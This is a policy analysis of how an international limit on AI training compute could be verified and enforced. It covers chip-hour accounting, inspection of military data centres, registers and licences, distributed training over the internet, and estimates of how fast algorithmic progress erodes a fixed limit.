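Armed forces already use the most advanced commercial models. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put such models on the American government's classified networks. Agencies have reportedly used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 four companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight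 companies on its classified systems.

Unclassified use is spreading too. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join Google's Gemini on its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About three million military and civilian staff can use the portal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The Intercept had to sue to get the contracts behind such work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses them to document close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

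A company's own restrictions are a weak substitute for a treaty. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The Pentagon had already turned to other suppliers.

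Almost all of this evidence concerns armed forces running models that companies have trained, which a training cap would allow. Little of it bears on whether any military trains frontier models itself. But the chips that run models can usually train them too, and MIRI's draft treaty would count adapting a model to secret data as training. Inspectors therefore need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden training in a building whose owner wants them to see as little as possible.

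### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues divide the inspection of a known site into two parts. Inspectors check that the declared work happened as described and broke no rule, and that it accounts for everything the chips did. Without the second check, a site could accurately report its permitted work and still hide a forbidden training run.

The second check is arithmetic. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If just 0.8% of them were unexplained, a forbidden run could fit in that share. The table gives this share for other sites and limits.

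| Chips at the site | Unexplained share that could hold 10^24 FLOP | Unexplained share that could hold 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 7.9% | The site is too small |
| 10,000 H100s | 0.8% | 79% |
| 100,000 H100s | 0.08% | 7.9% |

These figures assume that a developer could combine leftover hours from the whole year, which would often be impractical. Even so, they show that inspectors could tolerate errors of a few per cent at a very large site if the limit were 10^26 FLOP, but would need almost perfect accounts if it were 10^24. A strict limit makes it harder to check known sites as well as to find hidden ones.

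Researchers have proposed several ways to build these accounts. They differ in how much a military would have to reveal and how close they are to being ready for use.

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and saved weights | Nothing about the work until the owner hands over the data | Logging is simple, but protecting logs from a state is not |
| Re-running a sample of the work | Code, data and weights, to the machine that repeats the work | Needs jointly trusted computers, which are still a research goal |
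| Measuring power | How busy the site is, and when | Meters exist, but inspectors can't yet interpret them reliably |
| Monitoring network traffic | Anything that passes between chips, unless the analysis is confidential | Suitable devices and analysis are still in development |
| Limiting the links between chips | The number and layout of the chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
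| Controls on the chip | Potentially everything the chip does | On sale for commercial use, but not secure against a major power |
| Verified shutdown | The number of chips | Possible now |

### Logs and repeated work

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic scheme in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory for an inspector to retrieve. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show how it had produced those weights. The scheme also depends on tracking the chip supply.

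A site can keep such a log without showing anyone the weights. It records a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is calculated from the data but doesn't reveal it. If the owner later produces the data, an inspector can recalculate the string and confirm that the data hasn't changed.

The log proves that the owner has not altered the record since it was logged, but the record could have been false from the start. To check it, the inspector picks a random stretch of the training run, repeats the declared calculation from the weights saved at the start of that stretch, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

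The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If 5% of the recorded stretches are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the run has 10,000 stretches, the sample is 0.6% of the work. Repeating that share of a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 1,000 trusted H100s about three months.

The results will rarely match exactly, because computers can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation. The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, but a looser tolerance makes a false record harder to catch. Baker and colleagues list better tests for false records among the unsolved problems.

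For a military, the main difficulty is where to repeat the work, because the machine that repeats it needs the code, the data and the weights. Neither government would accept a machine that the other controlled, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing equipment that both trust "a tall order".

### Power, traffic and the links between chips

A power meter is less intrusive. Inspectors estimate how much electricity the declared work should have used and compare that with how much the site actually drew. If the declared work accounts for nine megawatts and the site drew ten, about a tenth of its activity is unexplained.

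According to the earlier table, a combined error of 5% would be small enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a site with 100,000 chips, but far too large for a limit of 10^24. Inspectors would also have to know how efficiently each kind of work runs, which Baker and colleagues say still needs research. Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from its pattern of power use, but *Mechanisms to Verify* says this would probably be difficult if a state is trying to deceive them. MIRI's plain-language summary of that report, from March 2026, suggests that temporary access to examples of a site's work would help inspectors learn which patterns come from permitted work, though a military would have to decide whether it could share any examples.

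Network taps provide far more detail, because they copy the data that chips exchange. A secure computer would check whether this traffic matches the declared work, without showing the traffic to a person. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster did only what its owner declared.

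Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection is fast enough to send text answers but too slow for a large training run.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, and its chips must share a two-byte correction for each weight after every training step, or 200 gigabytes in total. A fast link between racks of chips carries about 400 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes half a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes 23 days, and a thousand exchanges would take 63 years. The slow link could still carry around 25,000 word fragments a second. It would be less of a barrier to training methods that communicate less.

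Link limits are among the most promising methods for military sites that only run models. Inspectors have to examine the cables and keep monitoring them, but they don't need to see any code. The limits are useless at sites where the military is allowed to train models, because permitted training also needs fast links.

### Controls on the chip, and switching it off

Some leading chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, support confidential computing, which lets a chip process data without revealing it to outsiders and prove to them which program it ran. This provides much of what an inspector needs, but companies designed it for commercial customers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it good enough for commercial models but warns against assuming that it would protect state secrets against the United States or China.

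The proposed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design would put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In March 2026, MIRI's summary still presented it as a proposal and said that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker.

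It is harder to reassure armed forces that a monitoring device is not a spying tool when the device is part of the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Armed forces would have even more reason to object if a built-in feature could switch the chip off, since a rival might use that feature in a war. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would reduce the risk but might not satisfy a defence ministry.

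Inspectors can verify a shutdown without any of this technology. They can see that the power is off, seal the equipment and leave cameras and meters behind. They learn how many chips there are but not what the chips were doing. The military can't use the chips while they are shut down, so this method suits spare capacity much better than the computers an army depends on.

### How complete checks on inference would have to be

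A military that says it only runs finished models would probably combine link limits with a check on the models' answers. Inspectors would record a sample of questions and answers, put the same questions to a copy of the declared model on a trusted machine, and check whether the answers matched.

One published analysis concludes that the prototypes of such checks would probably do little to slow training. The main reason is the one given earlier for inference-only chips, that much of reinforcement learning consists of inference. The analysis sets out three standards and argues that meeting any one of them would probably make training impractical with today's methods:

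- Inspectors can account for more than 95% of a site's computation or memory.
- They erase the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They check the answers so precisely that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could be anything else.

The 95% standard is based on the assumption that a developer might already have 5% of its chips at secret sites. If so, a gap of less than 5% at the declared sites doesn't add much.

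No public prototype met any of the three standards when the analysis appeared. Prototypes that checked answers left about 1% unexplained, 100 times the limit. The author doubted that frequent erasure was practical but later added that the other two standards were probably achievable, with some prototypes likely within months. No published test appears to have met them since.

These standards are rough estimates from about a week's work, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The accompanying guess is that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that avoided the restrictions, but it does not cover a world in which powerful AI is already doing the research. A year would still be useful if governments spent it preparing stronger controls.

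The standards also differ in how much a military would have to reveal. To account for memory, inspectors could have the chips store random data that takes time to generate, then ask for pieces of it without warning. If the chips return them quickly, the data must already be in memory, leaving no room for an undeclared model. This reveals nothing about the permitted model or its users. Checking the model's answers, by contrast, requires a trusted machine to see the questions an intelligence agency asked, which may be the most sensitive information in the building.

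### The Oxford scheme

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues describes the most complete attempt to solve this problem. It assumes from the start that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. The scheme has five steps:

1. Both governments inspect all the hardware in the data centre and then monitor it continuously.
2. As the chips work, the system records commitments to the data, including the code and weights.
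3. The owner later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre. The two governments build, maintain and guard it together, but neither can read what is inside.
4. The neutral centre recalculates the commitments to confirm that it has received the true data.
5. It runs the other government's tests on the data and releases only the results.

The tests can also remain secret. Harack notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons might itself contain dangerous knowledge. Secrecy also prevents a developer from preparing a model to pass the test.

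The commitments in step 2 could come from confidential computing in the chips or from new devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues see important advantages in separate devices, which have a narrow purpose and don't need the most advanced manufacturing. The two governments could therefore make them together in an older chip factory, or test them without taking them apart. The researchers estimate that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, but the cost and difficulty of using the network version at scale remain uncertain. A data centre could also use both systems, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the other.

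Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. That forecast comes from people who want the work to go ahead, and few parts of the verification system have faced a determined attack. Baker and colleagues similarly outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect the technical checks to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress.

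In one trial, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on each other's private data without revealing that data. Harack says companies and regulators could use this approach on a large scale now. But the three organisations were cooperating, so the trial does not show that the method would withstand an attack by a hostile intelligence service.

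Step 3 is the hardest for a military to accept, because it would be sending encrypted copies of its code and models to a building that its rival helps to guard. Harack argues that this is safer than human inspection, because both governments can check a program line by line to ensure that it keeps nothing, whereas people remember what they have seen. That is true of ordinary leaks, but if the encryption failed, the rival could obtain the models themselves, which no inspector could memorise.

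Harack and colleagues discuss ways to make the scheme easier for security agencies to accept. Governments could keep AI data centres away from other sensitive sites, so that inspectors would see less. They could also house the computers in containers, let inspectors check them and fit monitoring equipment, and then move the containers to secret locations. Research has not yet shown that this second idea would work.

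Governments could also delay verification until the information was less sensitive. A delay reduces the value of a leak but gives a violator more time. In three months, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete 60% of a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A treaty could allow longer delays at small sites than at large ones, or require immediate checks on power and links but let the contents stay secret for longer.

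### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have already negotiated a compromise between inspection and military secrecy. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the accused government can't refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

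The accused government can, however, manage what the inspectors see. It may remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

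Several of these rules would suit AI. The neutral data centre, which releases a result but not the evidence behind it, resembles chemical analysis that gives only a yes or no. Inspectors could choose computer racks at random, as they choose buildings. Covers could hide labels and screens while leaving power cables and network links visible.

The right to log off computers would not suit AI, because inspectors would need to check the computers themselves. A government can protect its files at a chemical plant and still let inspectors look for nerve gas, but at an AI data centre the secret and the evidence are often the same data, so covers and locked doors can't separate them. An AI agreement would have to replace that right with the kind of confidential checks described above.

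The timetable is also too slow, because a government may keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter until 108 hours after they reach the country. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP. Unlike a chemical weapon, a training run may also leave no residue to find. Sites covered by an AI agreement would therefore need meters and logs that were already running before anyone made an accusation.

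The convention is better evidence that governments will accept such a rule than that the rule works, because no government requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Governments may hold back for fear that a search that finds nothing would embarrass them, or that a rival would demand an inspection in return. An AI agreement could rely less on accusations if it made monitoring routine at every large site. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what was inside a site they couldn't enter.

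Even the most discreet of these arrangements would reveal to a rival roughly how many chips a military has and where they were when inspectors counted them. Mathematical methods can hide what a chip is doing, but inspectors still have to see the chips to count them. The US government tried to keep even its budget request for spy agencies' chips secret, so a government may be reluctant to disclose this much.

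## Can limits reach small developers and training spread over many sites?

Unlike a military, a start-up or a university can't keep inspectors out of its buildings. Private developers are hard to police mainly because there are so many of them. Researchers have also learnt to train one model on chips in many places, joined by ordinary internet connections, so a large training run may no longer need a large cluster.

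### Who the smaller developers are

Marin, an open research project begun at Stanford University, shows what a group outside the big companies can now do. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the project had begun its largest run, using compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, and expected to finish pre-training on 1 December. The model has 535 billion parameters (its weights) but uses 23 billion of them for each word fragment. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run is planned to use about 2.7×10^24 FLOP over three months on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each. Those 792 chips are equal to about 1,800 H100s.

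A non-commercial project could therefore train a model with almost three times the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft sets its ban. GPT-6 Astra's training run would still be about 185 times larger, based on the earlier estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP.

Relatively few developers train models with the largest amounts of compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4, which took about 2×10^25 FLOP. Far more organisations could reach 10^24 FLOP. About 80 H100s running at 40% utilisation would get there in a year, and at $30,000 each they would cost $2.4 million. Many companies and universities could afford that, and others could rent the chips.

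Open-weight developers are not far behind closed developers in training compute. Rahman identifies Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the open model with the most training compute, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta released it in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which used less compute. GPT-6 Astra has since used about 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. These figures compare only compute, and a newer open model may be more capable than an older one trained with more.

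### Cloud checks, registers and licences

Small developers who rent chips are the easiest to reach, because a regulator can require a few cloud providers to check all their customers. Developers could evade these checks by dividing a training run among several providers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting a payment into small amounts to avoid money-laundering checks.

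Suppose providers must report any customer who uses more than 100,000 H100-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 690,000, so a customer who splits the run equally among ten providers uses about 69,000 at each and triggers no report. A regulator would notice the run only if it received all ten totals and knew who owned each account.

For developers with their own chips, the main tool is a register of clusters above a set size. The 2023 American executive order required owners to report clusters of chips connected by fast links if they could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft would register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The register should also record who uses the chips, because a list of owners alone might not have revealed that Marin was training on donated compute.

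Licensing is stricter, because developers need permission before training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that two, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, include licences for developers or users. Both proposals would regulate training runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban them above 10^27. Existing laws are less strict. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10^26, with fines of up to $1 million. Marin's planned run is below both thresholds.

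An international body could hardly supervise every small developer itself. It is more practical for national regulators to keep the registers, issue the licences and punish violators, while the international body audits their work and visits a sample of the sites. A government that wants to comply has good reason to enforce the rules, since violations by its own companies could put it in breach.

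The arrangement is weaker if a government enforces the rules loosely to help its own companies, or uses a private firm as cover for a state project. Other countries could mistake either for incompetence. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The international body would need the right to visit small sites without waiting for the national regulator to propose them.

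### How the burden grows as the threshold falls

The number of owners who must register depends heavily on the cluster size that triggers registration. At the end of 2025, small or unidentified owners outside China held about 3.36 million H100-equivalents. Dividing that total by the registration threshold gives the largest number of clusters of at least that size they could have.

| Cluster size that triggers registration or a licence | Where the threshold comes from | Most clusters these owners could have |
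|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | MIRI's draft | 210,000 |
| About 100 | *A Narrow Path* | 34,000 |
| About 1,000 | *Keep the Future Human* | 3,400 |
| About 100,000 | The 2023 American order | 34 |

The real numbers must be much lower, because some owners hold far more chips than the minimum. If each inspection team could visit 100 sites a year, visiting the maximum number of clusters every year would take 34 teams at a threshold of 1,000 chips and 2,100 at a threshold of 16.

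Small owners would also pay more in proportion to their size. If compliance takes one employee who costs $100,000 a year, that is about a fifth of the price of 16 H100s but 0.3% of the price of 1,000. Moving small clusters to larger sites, as MIRI's draft allows, could reduce this cost because the site's operator would do most of the paperwork.

Most individual academics would probably not have to register even under the strictest proposal. Rahman notes that workstations with four to eight chips and standard eight-chip servers fall well below a limit set at 16 H100s. The larger burden would fall on university groups that want to study big models. Huxiu reports that Marin first trained a series of smaller models to check its methods, using about 1% of the main run's compute. That is about 2.7×10^22 FLOP in total. Under MIRI's draft, the largest of these tests would therefore probably have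 needed advance approval, and the main run would have been illegal.

Marin would be unusually easy to inspect, because it publishes its code, data recipes and training records as it works. Publishing these would also help others copy its methods, so a regulator worried about dangerous models could not exempt a project just for being open.

Baker and colleagues avoid most of these costs by limiting their verification scheme to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. That boundary is sensible if only very large runs are dangerous, but it would not be enough to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

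### Training over slow connections

All of these registers are based on the assumption that chips must sit close together to train a large model. The usual method gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step the groups average their updates, so the copies stay identical. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

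An update for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. One data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second carries it in 2.8 seconds, and a data centre has many such links. An internet connection of 100 megabits per second takes more than three hours. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way at typical household upload speeds.

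Researchers have dealt with this mainly by exchanging updates less often. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for many steps before it contacts the others:

- change at one site = shared weights − that site's weights after its own steps
- new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average change across all sites

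The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so averaging their updates gives a slightly worse result than calculating one update together. Epoch AI reports that the method performed only slightly worse with 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts communication 500-fold.

Developers can also compress each update. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet with a method that sends only 64 of every 4,096 numbers and rounds those to two bits. Each site stores what it leaves out and adds it to a later update, so most of the information is delayed rather than lost. This method would shrink the 140-gigabyte update to about two gigabytes, including the data that records each number's position. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry that in under three minutes.

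In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google researchers Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) present a more fault-tolerant system, in which sites work independently and a fault at one does not stop the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the system trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that the model matched one trained in a single data centre. These links were well below the 25 gigabits per second at which MIRI's draft would count the sites as one cluster.

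*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies may also spread training over many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Enforcers would have little difficulty with such a run, because each site would be one of the largest data centres in the world. A run spread over many sites that are each too small to register would be harder to police.

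### What developers have trained over the internet

The table compares the main internet runs with Marin and GPT-6 Astra, which use conventional data centres.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (word fragments) | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Up to 14 machines with 112 H100s in total |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3×10^23 | Approved contributors over the internet |
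| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
| Marin (2026, planned) | 535 billion | 18.75 trillion | 2.7×10^24 | 792 data-centre chips |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not public | Not public | About 5×10^26 | More than 100,000 data-centre chips |

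*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the internet runs. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part and receive payment through a blockchain. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a much smaller model.

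Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models used different data and methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the result shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model, not that it can match the best models. Compute alone does not guarantee a competent model either, since a checkpoint of Consilience scored 24.2% on the same test, about what guessing would achieve.

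Even when the chips stay busy, the model learns less from each operation as more sites take part. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training in one place. Nobody has tested the method with nearly that many sites.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional runs. Compute for internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for conventional runs, so internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch thought the trends probably would not hold, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Covenant-72B still used about 1,000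 times less compute than GPT-6 Astra. If the 20-fold trend had held, an internet run would have reached roughly 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but none of the runs in the table comes close.

Training spread over many sites is much closer to reaching a strict limit. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP allowed under MIRI's proposed limit, so a run slightly more than twice as large would exceed it.

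### Whether distributed training defeats a limit

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the strongest sceptical position, held by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller. He says AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper is less categorical, but warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

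A simulation by Rahman, who works at MIRI, suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by using clusters too small to require registration. The hardware would cost from under $2 million for MIRI's limit to $3.8 billion for 10^26 FLOP.

The lower end of that range is more reliable than the upper end. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, although later results from Covenant-72B supported them at 72 billion parameters. He also assumes that the developer is willing to train for up to two years while investigators search, and can find enough fresh training data, which at 10^26 FLOP means tens of trillions of word fragments.

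Rahman concludes that a limit could still be enforced, because distributed training lets a violator use scattered chips but requires more of them, since they work less efficiently together. A chip register therefore remains useful even when no single building looks suspicious. More sites also mean more purchases, more maintenance and more people who might reveal the training. Investigators would need to coordinate raids, since the other sites could continue training after one was closed.

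He rates the possible countermeasures as follows.

| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
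| Registration of clusters with too much memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tested most of the measures against a real attempt. But the low rating for traffic monitoring is persuasive, because most internet traffic is encrypted and training of this kind can use less bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns, but says competent violators might evade detection.

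Registering sites by memory addresses a weakness in rules that count only processing power, since a site with plenty of memory can hold a larger model, which makes distributed training more efficient. Rahman proposed amending MIRI's original draft to include a memory limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s. He estimates that this would force a violator to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half. *The Closing Window* also considers monitoring smaller clusters, but this would cover the thousands of small owners discussed above.

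Whistleblower programmes could begin before any new chip technology is ready. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export controls. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training.

How much a chip register helps depends on how much compute the limit allows. If distributed training is half as efficient as training in one place, a violator could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year with about 160 H100s, far too few for their absence to show up in a national chip count. Matching GPT-6 Astra's compute in a year would take about 240,000 H100s if distributed training were one-sixth as efficient as training in one place. A private group could hardly buy that many unnoticed, but smugglers seem to have moved more than that into China, so a state might be able to get them.

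Distributed training also weakens bandwidth limits, which have been proposed for known sites. In an earlier example, a link of 100 kilobytes per second would have needed 63 years to carry a thousand updates for a 100-billion-parameter model. With compression like Covenant's, it would need about ten months. Inspectors could cut the link's speed to a tenth and still leave room for about 2,500 word fragments of answers per second. They can't slow the public internet in the same way, so bandwidth limits remain useful at inspected sites but don't help catch hidden ones.

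### Consumer graphics cards

Most registers would cover only specialised AI chips. Consumer graphics cards can also do the calculations needed for training, and millions of people own them for games or video editing. These cards have much less memory than data-centre chips, so one card cannot hold a large model during training.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, avoided this problem by dividing its model into seven parts. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that each contributor's machine held only one part and passed compressed results to the next. The run took 40 days and coped with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. It was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster.

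The 330 contributors did about as much useful work as 20 H100s running continuously. A similar network would need about 13,000 contributors to reach 10^24 FLOP in 40 days. It would need about 700,000 to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in a year, even if adding contributors caused no further loss of efficiency.

Volunteer computing projects have occasionally become very large. Epoch AI cites Folding@home, in which people donated computer time to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have performed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days if training could have used all of its capacity. At that rate, it would have passed MIRI's limit in five days but taken six and a half years to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

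A project that recruits strangers is also difficult to keep secret, because an investigator can join it. Pluralis ran a central service that admitted contributors and assigned their work, so a court could have stopped the run by ordering the company to shut that service down. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a court could have ordered Cloudflare to cut them off. Future networks may depend less on any one company, but for now a government can reach the organisers of these projects without finding every graphics card.

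Covenant counted at least 70 participants but could not tell exactly how many there were or who they were, because contributors could pass their blockchain identities to others. Governments would therefore find it hard to punish contributors individually, especially across borders, and would do better to act against organisers, payment systems and shared services.

A violator could buy its own graphics cards instead of recruiting strangers, but it would need many machines and a lot of electricity. Tracking bulk purchases would be an easier way to catch it than requiring every gamer to register a card.

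### Criminal groups

A criminal group would have trouble training a frontier model from scratch because it would need thousands of chips, skilled staff and months without interruption. Rahman expects purchases on that scale to be easy to detect when the buyers are private and operate in market economies. Investigators could look for orders split among front companies, as they already do with suspicious bank payments. A criminal group protected by a government would be much harder to stop, and other countries would have to treat it more like a state project.

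Criminals rarely need to train from scratch, however, because they can download an open-weight model and adapt it. After its main run, Covenant used 14.8 billion word fragments to train its model to follow instructions. This took about 6.5×10^21 FLOP, which is below even the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. 16 H100s could do it in 12 days. A criminal group could do a similar amount of further training without exceeding any proposed limit.

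Stopping this would mean monitoring almost every small cluster, including many that do harmless research. A limit on training therefore affects criminals mostly indirectly, by restricting the capability of the models they can download or steal.

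## How long would a compute limit last as training becomes cheaper?

Developers can do more with 10^24 FLOP every year, because they keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. A fixed limit therefore restrains developers less each year, even if nobody breaks it. How long it stays useful depends mainly on the speed of this progress, and published estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year.

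### Why the estimates differ so widely

The figure of 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The study's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, 2x to 6x. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it misses gains from improving a model afterwards.

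Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then used a simple formula:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. Estimating k requires families of models that share the same methods but differ in size, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. One family implies 4x a year and another 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x.

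The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up with an ability that some model already has. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took an index that averages ten tests and tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each score. The median fall in compute was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x, but the results for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x. His overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

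Catching up is faster partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues exclude the distilled models they can identify, because those models' training compute does not include the work that went into the stronger model. Scher includes them because a real imitator would also use distillation.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2025 study, objected that Scher's result depended on a few early models with unusually wasteful training. Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew the point. Two of his other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may do well partly because their developers prepared them for these particular tests. Many also reason at length before answering, so some of the compute has moved from training to inference, where Scher's method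 does not count it. Even so, Shah agrees that 3x is too low an estimate for catching up. When the two forecast how much the training compute needed to reach one score would fall over the next year, Scher expected 20-fold and Shah about 13-fold.

Including post-training does not seem to explain the whole gap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, which reflects post-training, and still estimated about 3.5x a year. That estimate relies on very few model families.

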